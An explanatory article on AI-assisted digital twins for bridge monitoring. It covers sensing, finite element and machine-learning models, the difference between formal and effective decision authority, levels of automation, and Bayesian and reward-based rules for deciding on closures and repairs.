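# Decision authority of AI-assisted digital twins in civil infrastructure: monitoring versus control

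## What structural monitoring and digital twins do

Structural health monitoring (SHM) is the repeated measurement of a structure with sensors to detect and track damage. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular structure. Engineers update it with data from the structure and use it to predict the structure's behaviour and inform decisions about it. Owners of bridges, dams and flood barriers use both, and the software increasingly relies on machine learning, in which programs infer their rules from data. Some of these systems only display readings. Others raise alarms or recommend weight limits and repairs, and a few operate the structure themselves.

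The Köhlbrand Bridge, in the port of Hamburg, carries more than 500 sensors. Their readings feed a digital twin that displays the bridge's structural health, according to a November 2025 account by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). Large monitoring systems usually combine several kinds of instrument. Strain gauges measure how much steel or concrete stretches under load. Accelerometers measure vibration, and displacement sensors measure how far a deck sags or a joint opens. Thermometers matter because a bridge expands and contracts as it warms and cools, and engineers have to allow for that movement before they attribute any change to damage. Acoustic sensors detect the sharp noise of a wire breaking inside a cable.

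A bridge owner needs to know whether the bridge can stay open, and to what loads. No sensor measures this, so engineers must infer it by working from strain to stress, then to remaining strength, and finally to a weight limit. Each step requires assumptions about parts of the bridge that have no sensors. The traditional evidence comes from inspections, which can be far apart. In Germany, a bridge gets a major inspection every six years and a simpler one midway between, according to *Digital twin technologies for bridge lifecycle management* (Kang, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a review of 76 papers on bridge twins. Damage can start and grow unnoticed between inspections, which is the main argument for continuous monitoring.

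### The ladder of diagnosis

SHM researchers grade monitoring methods by how much they can establish about damage. The usual grading comes from Rytter's *Vibrational Based Inspection of Civil Engineering Structures* (1993), a doctoral thesis from Aalborg in Denmark, and it has four levels:

1. Is there damage?
2. Where is it?
3. How severe is it?
4. How much service life does the structure have left?

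Later authors adopted the scheme with small changes. Kołakowski, for instance, lists five questions, adding the type of damage between its location and its extent.

The owner's question belongs at the highest of these levels, and most monitoring methods work at lower ones. Doebling, Farrar and colleagues (1996) reviewed the vibration methods of the time for Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Damage Identification and Health Monitoring of Structural and Mechanical Systems*, and placed nearly all of them at levels 1 to 3. They noted that predicting remaining life belongs to other disciplines, such as fracture mechanics and fatigue analysis. Worden and Manson (2007) argued for machine learning in *The application of machine learning to structural health monitoring* with the same reservation, saying that it offers a natural framework "at least" for the first three levels.

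Even level 1 is harder than it sounds. The common approach is to watch a structure's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates when something sets it moving. For the simplest case, a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, the frequency is

f = (1/2π) √(k/m).

Damage lowers a structure's vibration frequency by reducing its stiffness, but frequency varies only with the square root of stiffness, so a spring that loses 10% of its stiffness vibrates about 5% more slowly. On a bridge, a crack or cut has an even smaller effect because every part of the span contributes to each of the main frequencies. Doebling and colleagues cite tests on the I-40 bridge in which engineers cut into a main girder until its stiffness at the centre had fallen by 96.4%. This reduced the bending stiffness of the whole cross-section by 21%, but the frequencies showed no significant reduction. Frequencies also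 give little indication of where the damage is. Researchers have therefore looked for more informative measurements, and for models that can extract more information from them.

### Physical models and learned models

The standard physical model is the finite element model. An engineer divides the bridge into many small pieces, or elements, each simple enough that a short equation relates the forces on it to its deformation. Software then assembles the pieces into one large system of equations,

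K u = F,

where F holds the loads, u the displacements they cause, and K the stiffness of the whole structure. Solving for u gives the strain and stress at every point, including all the places without a sensor. If the engineer adds the distribution of mass, the same stiffness matrix yields the natural frequencies and the shapes in which the bridge vibrates. The model can also answer hypothetical questions, such as what happens if a bearing seizes or a heavier lorry crosses.

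When an engineer builds such a model from drawings, its output usually differs from measurements on the real bridge, because supports are stiffer or looser than the designer assumed and material properties differ from their nominal values. Model updating means adjusting these uncertain quantities until the output matches the measurements. *A Vehicle-Integrated Approach to Digital Twin Deployment for Bridges* (2026) reports updating a simplified numerical model of the Old Ada Bridge. The first measured frequency was 2.975 Hz and the initial model gave 3.220 Hz, an error of 8.24%. The error for the second frequency was 17.65%. Updating reduced these errors to 0.02% and 0.27%. Because the initial errors differed so much, scaling all the stiffness by one factor could not have removed both, so the updating had to change some properties relative to others.

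Those last figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had tuned the model to the same frequencies they compared it with. In a more informative step, they repeated the updating with measurements from the intact bridge and three damaged states, and found that the model then generalized better to conditions other than the intact one.

Damage can also be detected without a physical model. In the data-driven approach that Worden and Manson describe, a program learns a statistical model of the structure in its normal condition and flags new measurements that are very improbable under that model. This is unsupervised learning, which needs no examples of damage. Supervised learning requires measurements that someone has already labelled, for example as "intact" or "cracked girder", but bridge owners seldom have measurements from both the undamaged and damaged states. *Digital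 Twins for Bridge Management* (2026), by an international group of bridge specialists, notes that training on undamaged data alone allows a program to detect damage and perhaps to locate it. Estimating the severity of damage requires data from damaged states or a physical model.

Machine learning does more in a digital twin than sort signals into normal and abnormal. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) distinguish three roles for it across engineering.

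One use of AI in digital twins is to replace slow simulations with fast ones. A detailed finite element model may take too long to run thousands of times, or to run while a storm is passing. Engineers can run it in advance for many cases and train a program, known as a surrogate, to reproduce the results almost instantly. A surrogate trained this way inherits any errors in the original model. The Old Ada researchers plan to use their updated model to develop and test a surrogate that is a type of neural network called a Fourier neural operator.

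The second role is to turn raw observations into information an engineer can use. This includes sorting vibration signals and analyzing images. Kang and colleagues describe twins that take in drone photographs, on which trained programs mark areas of cracking or spalling (concrete breaking away from the surface). The twin links pictures of the same spot from different dates to build a history of the damage. Photographs show only the surface, however, so the state of the steel inside remains unknown. Lynn Hiel, a senior bridge engineer at the California Department of Transportation, described a simpler use to ASCE, which is condensing sensor data into trends and summaries for maintenance engineers.

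In the third role, the program helps choose the action. It may speed up a search for the best option or learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each estimated state of the structure. Few examples exist on bridges so far. Most of the twins that Kang and colleagues reviewed assess current condition, fewer predict future condition, and a handful recommend maintenance.

### Model, shadow and twin

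People use the term "digital twin" loosely. *Digital Twins for Bridge Management* surveyed owners, some of whom meant a schematic drawing with readings attached, others a three-dimensional scan, and others a finite element model updated with measurements. In *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning*, Wagg, Burr and colleagues (2025) observe that specialists from different fields often misunderstand each other when discussing twins, and they advise scepticism, particularly towards commercial vendors' promises.

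The most common way to classify these systems comes from manufacturing. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) sorts them by how data move between the physical object and its digital counterpart. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand in both directions. For example, an engineer types in inspection results, reads the output and acts on it. A digital shadow receives data automatically from the object but sends nothing back automatically. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so a change in the computer can change the object. A bridge's digital twin might turn the traffic lights red when its estimate of the load passes a limit. Kritzinger and colleagues found plenty of literature on models and shadows but little on twins in this strict sense.

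*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, defines a digital twin more broadly. The twin must imitate the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, take in data from that system as it changes, be able to predict, and inform "decisions that realize value". The Academies also treat two-way interaction as central, but they allow the path from the twin back to the real system to run through a person, who may decide alone with the twin's support or share the decision with it. Chen and colleagues quote this definition with the verb "drives" where the Academies wrote "informs". That wording changes the twin's role from providing a forecast that an engineer weighs against other evidence to providing one that itself closes the road.

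Bridge engineers mostly follow the broader reading. *Digital Twins for Bridge Management* states that the two-way link need not involve automatic control, and that on bridges it usually consists of updated assessments and forecasts that people use to plan inspections and repairs. *Digital Twins Need Feedback* (2026) is stricter in tone. It objects that the label now covers dashboards, visualisations and almost any other computation about a physical object, and holds that feedback separates a twin from ordinary modelling. On either view, a buyer or regulator cannot tell from the label alone how much the software decides.

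Chen and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of existing digital twin studies demonstrate any feedback from the virtual model to the physical system. They take the figure from Kreuzer and colleagues, who reviewed 149 studies of twins with an artificial intelligence component across many fields. The figure covers only published research, so commercial installations could differ. Kreuzer and colleagues also found that only a small portion of the studies used real-time data from a physical system, so many of the twins would not qualify even as digital shadows.

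In the survey, 17 of 52 bridge owners said they use digital twins, and 41 of 46 were interested in trying them on individual bridges. The organisers recruited respondents largely through professional networks and acknowledge that people already interested in the technology may have been more likely to respond. Respondents' definitions also varied widely, so the 17 owners may be using the term for quite different things.

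### Who decides about a bridge today

Decision authority, the power to decide what is done with a structure, lies with people, usually several. The owner, typically a public road or rail authority, pays for the bridge, orders repairs and sets load limits. The inspecting engineer examines the bridge, rates its condition, calculates what it can carry and advises the owner. The traffic authority puts up signs, closes lanes and diverts vehicles. One agency may fill two or all three of these roles, and inspection law differs between countries. So far, monitoring has given these people more evidence without replacing any of them. Kang and colleagues reviewed digital twins of bridges and found none that could start a repair or divert traffic without a human decision. They attribute this to safety requirements and the need for human control over public infrastructure.

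*Keeping watch on a one-of-a-kind bridge* (University of Washington Department of Civil & Environmental Engineering, 2026) describes a digital twin that researchers at the university have built for operating and maintaining the Homer M. Hadley Memorial Bridge near Seattle. The bridge carries the I-90 motorway across Lake Washington on floating concrete pontoons, and in March 2026 it became the first floating bridge in the world to carry light rail. The twin's computer model combines data from sensors inside the pontoons with weather data, the pontoons' GPS positions and the tension in the anchor cables. Maintenance staff click on a sensor in a three-dimensional view of the bridge to see the conditions at that spot.

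Vince Horn, a bridge keeper with the state transportation department, has set up alerts for rising wind and changing conditions. Crews used to go out on the water during storms to check wave height, but now they can monitor cable strain and pontoon movement in near real time. The data reach the platform automatically, and Horn and his colleagues decide how to respond. The system is therefore a digital shadow in Kritzinger's terms, although its builders call it a twin.

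## What it means for a digital twin to have decision authority

The operators of the Hadley Bridge have the right to decide how to respond to a storm, but their decision depends heavily on what the twin shows them. If a faulty sensor shows normal tension in a cable that is about to fail, they will probably keep the bridge open to traffic. The displayed reading may therefore determine the outcome, even though the operators make the decision.

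Decision authority is the power to decide what is done with a structure, and it can be formal or effective. Formal authority is assigned by law, contract or procedure, and is usually easy to look up because a statute or an operating manual names the holder. Effective authority is the degree to which the twin's output determines what happens in practice, whoever signs the decision. Identifying it requires observing what people do with the output.

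A digital twin has decision authority when people let its output determine, or mostly determine, what happens. The phrase is shorthand, because software cannot hold office or answer to a court. People may set up this arrangement openly, as with the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands, whose software closes it without human approval. The arrangement can also develop without anyone choosing it.

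*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model with a principal, who has the right to choose a project, and an agent, who investigates the possible projects for her. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and he learns it with probability e. If she knows, she picks the project she prefers. If only he knows, she approves his proposal, because a choice of her own might turn out worse. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, although he has no right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call this real authority.

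An engineer who receives a twin's recommendations is in a similar position. Suppose, for illustration, that she has time to assess one case in ten herself and the twin makes a recommendation in nine out of ten. The twin's recommendations then determine the outcome in (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 81%, of cases.

How much she checks depends on what she gains by it. In the model, the principal's expected payoff is

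E B + (1 − E) e α B − g(E),

where B is the value of her preferred project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's preferred project, and g(E) is the cost of finding out for herself. Before costs, each unit of E is worth (1 − eα)B to her. If eα is 0.5, checking is worth half of B, and if eα is 0.95, it is worth only a twentieth. The better the adviser, the less reason she has to check, and the more decisions pass to the adviser. A good twin would gain effective authority in the same way.

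The parallel is not exact. Unlike the agent, a twin has no career or preferences of its own, though its developers may have built it to minimise repair costs when the owner cares more about keeping traffic moving. Aghion and Tirole also assume that an informed agent knows the payoffs perfectly, whereas a twin's estimate can be badly off. Their model therefore leaves out the risk an engineer takes by no longer checking a twin because it has been right so far.

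### Five steps from reporting to acting

A twin can stand at any of five steps:

1. It reports. The twin displays readings or estimates, and people decide whether to look and what to do.
2. It raises an alarm. The software compares a value with a trigger level, the value at which a prescribed response begins, and notifies someone.
3. It recommends an action, such as lowering the weight limit or inspecting a particular joint.
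4. It acts unless a person stops it. It might turn the traffic lights red after a five-minute delay during which an operator can cancel.
5. It acts alone, and nobody has to approve or gets a chance to object.

The main distinction is between a digital twin that recommends an action and one that acts unless an operator stops it, because they differ in what happens when nobody responds. Without a response, a recommendation to close a bridge leaves it open, whereas a twin that acts unless stopped closes it.

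Some designs combine features of two steps. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a survey of artificial intelligence in digital twins, describes an assistant that recommends an action, explains its reasoning and executes the task once someone approves. This assistant belongs with the systems that recommend, because a person still decides whether the task is carried out.

Researchers more often classify twins by capability. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) describes a common classification of monitoring, predictive, prescriptive and autonomous twins. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) has a similar scale that begins with a standalone twin, often built before the physical object exists. These classifications are based on how much the software can compute, which is a poor guide to how much it decides. A twin that forecasts fatigue decades ahead may run on a researcher's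 computer and have no effect on any structure. A simple float switch wired to a gate has complete control of the gate, though it makes no predictions. The top level in *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* also includes outputs that affect the physical system "automatically or semi-automatically", so it does not distinguish systems that a person can stop from those that nobody can.

A closer fit comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The five steps correspond roughly to these functions as follows.

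| Step | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Software | Shared | Person | Person |
| Raises an alarm | Software | Software | Person | Person |
| Recommends an action | Software | Software | Software proposes, person selects | Usually a person |
| Acts unless stopped | Software | Software | Software, subject to a veto | Software |
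| Acts alone | Software | Software | Software | Software |

For bridges, the analysis column deserves more attention than it usually gets, because analysis alone can largely settle the engineer's decision. An engineer who receives a strain reading still has to work out what it implies for the strength of the girder. If the software instead reports "capacity below legal load", the engineer has little left to decide.

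Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose what to automate, and they stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning challenge the belief that levels of automation are useful for designing highly automated systems. They also doubt that existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. Their criticism concerns whether a given level predicts how well people will perform. The five steps have the more modest purpose of describing what a system does by default, and even for that they need supplementing in awkward cases.

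### Cases that the steps do not settle

If no rule requires anyone to read a dashboard and nobody does, it has no effective authority. But owners usually change other practices when they install one. At the Hadley Bridge, a screen now replaces trips out on the water in storms. After such a change, nobody goes to look if the display seems normal, and no one records that as a decision.

A digital twin that only raises alarms can still effectively close a bridge if standing orders require the operator to act on them. Suppose the duty operator must close the road within ten minutes of a red alarm. She carries out a choice that the author of the instruction made long before, so the software and the instruction together behave much like a system that acts alone. If she may first look at a camera and cancel the closure, she regains some authority, provided that ten minutes and a camera are enough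 to tell a real alarm from a false one. A twin's step therefore depends on the procedures around it as well as on its software.

A rule that a bridge must close when its sensors fail is a more unusual case, because the closure follows from a missing output. Such a rule is part of conditional operation, the arrangement under which some German bridges with acoustic monitoring stay open. The rule is sensible, since without it a bridge with dead sensors would stay open by default. But it also gives whoever maintains the sensors some control over the bridge, because a contractor who lets a battery run flat closes the road just as an engineer's order would. Effective authority therefore has to include the effect of a missing output.

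A digital twin that ranks repairs by urgency can determine how long a bridge waits, even though the twin at most recommends and a manager approves the programme. If the budget covers twelve bridges a year and the order does not change, the bridge in 121st place waits ten years without anyone having decided that it should.

*Auditable Closed-Loop AI Agents for Urban Bridge Digital Twins* (Shinohara, 2026) shows how far such narrowing can go, using a pilot on records of 1,733 bridges in the Japanese city of Utsunomiya. The pilot combined inspection records with satellite measurements of ground and structure movement. The system produced 500 priority cards with supporting evidence, then 108 inspection or patrol tasks chosen to fit the available capacity, and a 30-year maintenance schedule. If each task concerns a different bridge, the tasks cover about 6% of the bridges. The city has not put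 the system into live use.

Shinohara took care to keep formal authority with the manager. The database stores observations, estimated conditions, proposed plans and approved decisions as separate kinds of record, so that nobody can mistake a recommendation for an approval, and the software agent has no permission to approve anything. These safeguards protect the manager's right to decide about the 108 tasks on the list, but they do less to protect her authority over the roughly 1,600 bridges outside it. To check whether the ranking wrongly left out a bridge, the manager would have to examine many of them herself, which is the work the ranking was meant to save her.

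The last awkward case is a trigger level that a program learns from data. An engineer can calculate a level, for example the strain at which the steel reaches its permitted stress, and can explain what a reading above it means. A program might instead set the level at the 99.9th percentile of past readings. At one reading every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year, about 53 readings a year will exceed the level if the bridge behaves as before. The level identifies readings that are unusual for this bridge, whether or not they are dangerous. If the program also relearns the level every year, slow deterioration can raise it, and the bridge may weaken without setting off the alarm.

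Chen and colleagues discuss a related problem with the thresholds operators use to decide when to update a twin's model. They doubt that a single threshold can work for a system's whole life, because the scale of the measured error may shift after each update or when operating conditions change. The comparison is loose, since those thresholds govern software maintenance, not road closures. But it does suggest that someone has to keep reviewing a learned trigger level, and that approving the method years ago does not count as approving the current level.

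### The argument that monitoring can amount to control

Several of these cases point the same way, and the argument behind them is short:

- Whatever reliably determines the outcome holds effective authority.
- People who lack the time or means to check an output usually follow it.
- So where people lack the time or means to check a twin, its output usually determines the outcome, and a twin that formally only monitors holds effective authority.

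The argument depends mostly on the claim that people usually follow what they cannot check. Aghion and Tirole treat this as sensible behavior. In their account, a principal who oversees too many activities loses effective control because she has no time to learn about each, and urgent decisions have the same effect. Both conditions are familiar in bridge management, where a few engineers may look after hundreds of structures and an alarm can come in the middle of the night. *Harnessing Hybrid Digital Twinning for Decision-Support in Smart Infrastructures* (Liang, Moya and colleagues, 2025) focuses on decisions during and just after an incident, which often have to be fast. A twin could help most with these decisions, but they also leave engineers the least time to check it.

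Engineers need the means to challenge a twin's output as well as the time. Liang and colleagues favour twins that combine data with a physical model, partly because people can interpret and validate the predictions more easily. If they are right, an engineer who can trace a warning to a stiffness value and a load case can more easily challenge it than one who receives only a score. The design of the model would then affect how much authority its output gains.

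Engineers do not always follow outputs they cannot check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal approves a proposal she cannot check only because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. An engineer whose alarms have nearly all been false may reasonably expect the opposite and ignore the next one. The argument is therefore strongest for outputs with a good record, and evidence on how people respond to warnings is needed to show when they follow unchecked outputs.

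An engineer who sets a trigger level, such as "close at 40 millimetres", seems to make the decision in advance if a sensor measures the quantity directly and she derived the limit from the strength of the structure. The twin then only detects that the limit has been reached. The case for attributing the decision to her is weaker where the twin computes the quantity. If the rule is to close when estimated capacity falls below a limit, the engineer has fixed the limit, but the model produces the estimate, and two defensible models could give estimates on opposite sides of the limit. If the trigger level is learned, she has not fixed the limit either.

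The right to refuse a digital twin's recommendations gives people control only to the extent that they have the information and time to judge them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can always refuse her subordinate's proposals, but she still loses control of most decisions when she is uninformed. Between people, the right to refuse also gives a subordinate a reason to prepare important matters well if he expects his superior to look closely at them. With a twin, it can have that effect only through the developers, and only if someone records the refusals and reports them back.

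Influence over decisions does not give a digital twin formal authority, meaning a right to be obeyed or the standing to answer for a decision. It can give the twin effective authority, which is a matter of degree and which an owner can use to identify where an error would do harm. If a thermometer's reading reliably determines whether a highway crew spreads salt, someone should test the thermometer, even though nobody thinks it is in charge. The same applies, with more at stake, to a twin whose output determines when a bridge closes. European Union law on AI uses a comparable idea, and its test is whether a system materially influences a decision.

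This kind of influence can in principle be measured, but not by agreement alone. An engineer may follow 95 of 100 recommendations because she would have chosen the same actions anyway. A better test is to have her record her judgment before she sees the output. If she would have acted differently in 40 of the 100 cases and changed her mind in 35 of those, the output determined 35 decisions. If she cannot form a judgment without the twin, the owner also learns that she depends on it.

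### Whether a true twin must act automatically

The question of authority overlaps with the dispute over what counts as a digital twin. Kritzinger and colleagues require automatic feedback to the structure, while the National Academies also accept feedback through a person.

*Missing Dimensions*, a position paper by Bordeleau and Mark van den Brand (2026), argues for a broader definition of a digital twin that does not require automated control. It lists the features that most accounts consider essential: a two-way data link, a digital state that keeps pace with the real one, a faithful representation and the ability to reason about the object through the model. Because none of these requires automated control, the paper argues, a system that helps people decide is fully a digital twin. In its example of a smart building, software may well adjust the ventilation by itself when a fault appears,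 but an automatic change to one person's surroundings may conflict with needs that the system has not recorded. On this view, a twin should advise more and act less as it reaches further into human and social matters.

Bridges are hard to place in that scheme. It would favour automation for a girder, which is purely engineered, but advice for closing the road above it, because a closure cuts off commuters and ambulances.

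Liang and colleagues are more permissive still. They allow information in an infrastructure twin to flow one way or both ways, depending on the application, so their definition includes digital shadows. Yet they also say that twins should close the loop between the digital and physical assets to add value. Chen and colleagues come closest to the opposite view, at least in emphasis, because they treat decision-making as the defining function of a twin rather than an application built on top of it. Wagg and colleagues mention a proposal by Korenhof and colleagues that twins are "steering representations". The phrase suggests a way to resolve the dispute, because a representation can steer an object through the people who rely on it.

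An auditor can apply the strict definition by checking how the system is connected, but the definition does not measure authority. If standing orders require a person to close the road after an alarm, nothing flows back automatically, so Kritzinger and colleagues would have to class the system as a digital shadow, although its output stops the traffic. Conversely, the National Academies count changes to the sensors as feedback from the twin to the physical side, so a twin that automatically directs its instruments to a suspicious joint closes the loop without affecting any vehicles. For an owner, it is more useful to follow the Academies' advice to define the twin's intended use and the human's role early in the design. Those choices help determine which data the person needs, how much uncertainty is acceptable and how the screen should present it.

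### The open question of allocation

The human's role may need to change with conditions, since a twin might deserve trust on an ordinary weekday but very little during a flood that its model has never covered. Chen and colleagues therefore ask, but do not answer, how designers can allocate decision authority adaptively among human operators, AI agents and automated execution. The allocation would depend on the model's validity, the uncertainty of its estimate, the safety constraints and the consequences of the proposed action. They note that requiring manual approval for everything limits the speed of real-time operation, and that unrestricted execution is inappropriate while the model's validity is in doubt.

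Current systems can test a candidate action in the twin before executing it, but people have generally set the conditions for acting in advance. In the frameworks in *Digital Twin AI*, for example, a person steps in once uncertainty or risk passes a predefined threshold. Chen and colleagues want systems to adapt to the situation when choosing whether to execute an action or ask a human.

Two of their criteria are hard to meet on a bridge. Validity is hard to establish during operation because the structure's true condition is mostly hidden, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data for checking a model may arrive late or never. Uncertainty estimates come from the model being checked, so they may be misleadingly small in conditions that the model fails to represent.

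Consequences are easier to work with because engineers can assess them in advance. Closing a sound bridge causes delay, expense and sometimes danger on the diversion route, while leaving a failing one open can kill people. An owner could therefore let software close a bridge on its own but require an engineer to inspect it before it reopens. Under this rule, nobody would have to estimate how valid the model is at the moment of the alarm, though frequent false alarms would make the rule expensive.

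Adaptive allocation also shifts some authority in a way that people may overlook. If software determines which cases go to an engineer, she can correct only those cases. A fault that makes the twin underestimate its uncertainty would keep the worst cases from reaching her, and her record of approvals would still look normal.

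## How a twin turns sensor readings into a recommended action

The simplest rule for closing a bridge compares two costs. Let p be the probability that the bridge will collapse today if it stays open, C the cost of a collapse, and c the cost of closing for the day. The owner should close when

p C > c,

which is the same as closing when p exceeds c/C. Suppose, for illustration, that closing costs 50,000 euros a day and a collapse costs 100 million. The threshold is then 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000 a day.

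The owner cannot read p off a sensor. A monitoring system provides an alarm that is sometimes wrong, and the owner has to work out how far the alarm should raise the probability. That depends on how likely a collapse was beforehand. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 95% of dangerous days, meaning days on which the open bridge would collapse, and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of collapse after an alarm is

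0.95 p / (0.95 p + 0.01 (1 − p)).

The table applies this imaginary detector to two bridges.

| | Badly deteriorated bridge | Sound bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Daily risk before the alarm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Daily risk after the alarm | about 0.0094 | about 0.0000095 |
| Expected loss from staying open | about 940,000 euros | about 950 euros |
| Cost of closing | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
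| Cheaper choice | Close | Stay open |

About 99 in 100 alarms on the deteriorated bridge are false, but closing it after each alarm is still right because 100 closures cost 5 million euros and prevent, on average, slightly less than one collapse costing 100 million. On the sound bridge, only about one alarm in 105,000 is genuine, so an owner who closed it every time would spend about 5 billion euros for each collapse prevented.

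The same alarm from the same detector therefore justifies opposite actions, depending on the risk estimated beforehand from inspections, calculations and judgment. With these costs, an alarm justifies closure if the risk was already above about 1 in 190,000 a day. Collapses are so rare that an engineer has little evidence for judging whether a particular bridge is above that threshold.

Experience with the bridge will not help the operator much either. The deteriorated bridge produces three or four alarms a year, but only about one genuine alarm every 29 years. An operator who followed the rule correctly for a decade would probably see only false alarms.

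With no detector to raise an alarm, an owner following the rule would keep the deteriorated bridge open, because a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 is below the threshold. That adds up to about 3.6% a year, which few road authorities would knowingly accept. Either 100 million euros understates the cost of a collapse, or owners need an upper limit on risk that applies however expensive closure is. The rule also treats each day separately, as if the owner could not collect more data and decide again tomorrow.

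### Allowing for later decisions

Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, extend the rule to a series of decisions. At each date their software compares closing now with staying open and deciding again later:

V(b) = min { W(b), q F + γ (1 − q) E[V(b′)] }.

Here b is the belief, the probabilities of the bridge's possible conditions. W is the expected cost of issuing a warning and closing, q is the probability of failure before the next decision, and F is the cost of failure with traffic on the bridge. The factor γ discounts later costs, and b′ is the belief after the next batch of data. The simple rule lacks the last term, which accounts for the chance to close later with better information.

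This model counts rebuilding expenses, deaths, detours and lost time as losses from a failure. A timely closure prevents the deaths, but drivers or rail passengers still face detours and delays. The software simulates many possible futures, calculates the total loss each candidate threshold would have produced in them, and adopts the threshold with the lowest loss. It repeats this as data arrive, so the threshold changes.

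Li and colleagues tested the method on records from a steel bascule bridge in Sweden that had a member crack during monitoring. For the two sensors near the crack, the best threshold was a predicted failure probability of about 6.2 in 10,000. The expected cost was 3.31 million euros if the initial threshold was kept throughout and 1.287 million if it was updated regularly. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers used five later sets of measurements in place of forecasts, which an operator at the time could not have done. They describe the test as a retrospective demonstration.

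A method tested on a cable-stayed bridge in China forecast the coming year's data. It called for a warning in the 53rd month about a cable in which inspectors found broken wires in the sixth year, but not about a second, healthy cable. This is encouraging, but two cables are too few to estimate how often the method would lead to a needless bridge closure.

The threshold is hard to apply to another bridge, and Li and colleagues present it as conditional on their assumed costs. They explain its low value by noting that failure usually costs far more than disruption. Yet by their figures for the Swedish bridge, a year of detours and delays costs about 4.3 million euros and a failure about 22 million, including ten deaths at 1.67 million each. If the owner had to close the bridge now or never, closure would be worth its cost only if the risk of failure exceeded about one in five. The option of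 closing later changes this calculation, but the wide gap between that risk and the threshold suggests that the details of the simulation also matter a great deal.

### From vibration to action on a simulated railway bridge

Software can also compute the whole policy in advance and then look up the action for the current state. Chen and colleagues distinguish this policy-based route from optimisation at the moment of decision and from a third route that relies on encoded expert knowledge.

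*A digital twin framework for civil engineering structures* (Torzoni, Tezzele and colleagues, 2023) gives a full example of the policy-based route. Its main case is the Hörnefors railway bridge in Sweden, a concrete structure with a 15.7-metre span. The bridge is real, but the researchers simulated all the measurements, damage and repairs.

A finite element model generated the training data because no records of the bridge in a damaged state were available. The model divided the structure into six regions and represented damage as a 30% to 80% loss of stiffness in one region. A simplified, faster version then produced 10,000 records of trains crossing with different speeds, axle loads and damage. Each record contained the displacements that ten sensors would have measured over 1.5 seconds, with noise added.

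One neural network learned to identify the damaged region, if there was one, from these records. Six more networks each learned to estimate the stiffness loss in one region. The researchers divided the range of stiffness loss into six bands for each region, which gives 36 damaged states and one undamaged state.

In tests on noisy records from the full finite element model, the networks identified the correct state in 91.39% of cases, and most errors confused neighbouring bands in the same region. A confusion matrix tabulates how often the networks report each of the 37 possible states for each true state.

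The confusion matrix matters in service because the software does not simply adopt the networks' latest answer. After each train it takes the previous belief, allows for possible deterioration since then, and combines the result with the new reading:

new probability of state d ∝ P(reading | d) × Σ P(d | d′) × (old probability of d′).

The sum runs over all earlier states d′. P(reading | d) comes from the confusion matrix, so a reading that the networks often get wrong shifts the belief less.

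To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose the current belief places a region in the 35–45% band with certainty, and the networks now report 45–55%. They report that band in 90% of the cases where it is correct, and in 5% of the cases where the true band is the one below. If the chance of moving up a band between trains is 3%, the probability of the worse band rises only to 36%. A second identical reading raises it to 91%. The update thus filters out stray readings but responds more slowly to real damage. In the Hörnefors simulation, the twin's estimate lagged behind the true state by up to two steps.

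The last component is the policy, which determines which of three actions the twin recommends at each step: continue as normal, admit only trains carrying less than 18 tonnes per axle, or fully repair the bridge. Torzoni and colleagues gave each action and each condition a reward in arbitrary units.

| Action or condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Carry on | +30 |
| Admit only lighter trains | +27 |
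| Repair | −250 |
| No damage | 0 |
| Stiffness loss δ, below 79% | 4 − exp(5δ) |
| Stiffness loss of 79% or more | −250 |

The formula's penalty rises with damage, from about 2 points a step for a 35% loss to about 8 for a 50% loss and about 22 for a 65% loss.

The researchers computed the policy with value iteration, a standard method for planning over many steps. It assigns every state s a value, the total discounted reward that the owner can expect from there with the best choices:

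V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

R is the reward from the table, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a, and γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The calculation starts with a guess for every value and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The policy is the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

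Under the resulting policy, trains run normally until a region has lost about 35% of its stiffness. From that point the twin recommends admitting only lighter trains, and from 65% it recommends repair. In a simulated run of 60 steps, the twin went through these recommendations in order as damage grew in one region, then did much the same when damage appeared in another.

### What the designers decided in advance

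The recommendation "admit only lighter trains" depends as much on choices the twin's designers made before the first train crossed, most importantly the rewards, as on the condition of the bridge. An engineer who receives it may mistake it for a finding about the bridge alone.

Restricting the trains gives up 3 points a step but lowers the assumed chance of damage moving to the next band from 0.1 to 0.03. With the discount, restriction is worthwhile when moving to that band would lose more than 3 / (0.9 × 0.07), or about 48 points, of future reward. A rough calculation using the middle of each damage band reproduces the published policy. If restricted running earned 18 points instead of 27, with the same sensors, networks and bridge, the same calculation would give a policy under which trains are never restricted and heavy ones keep running until the repair at 65%.

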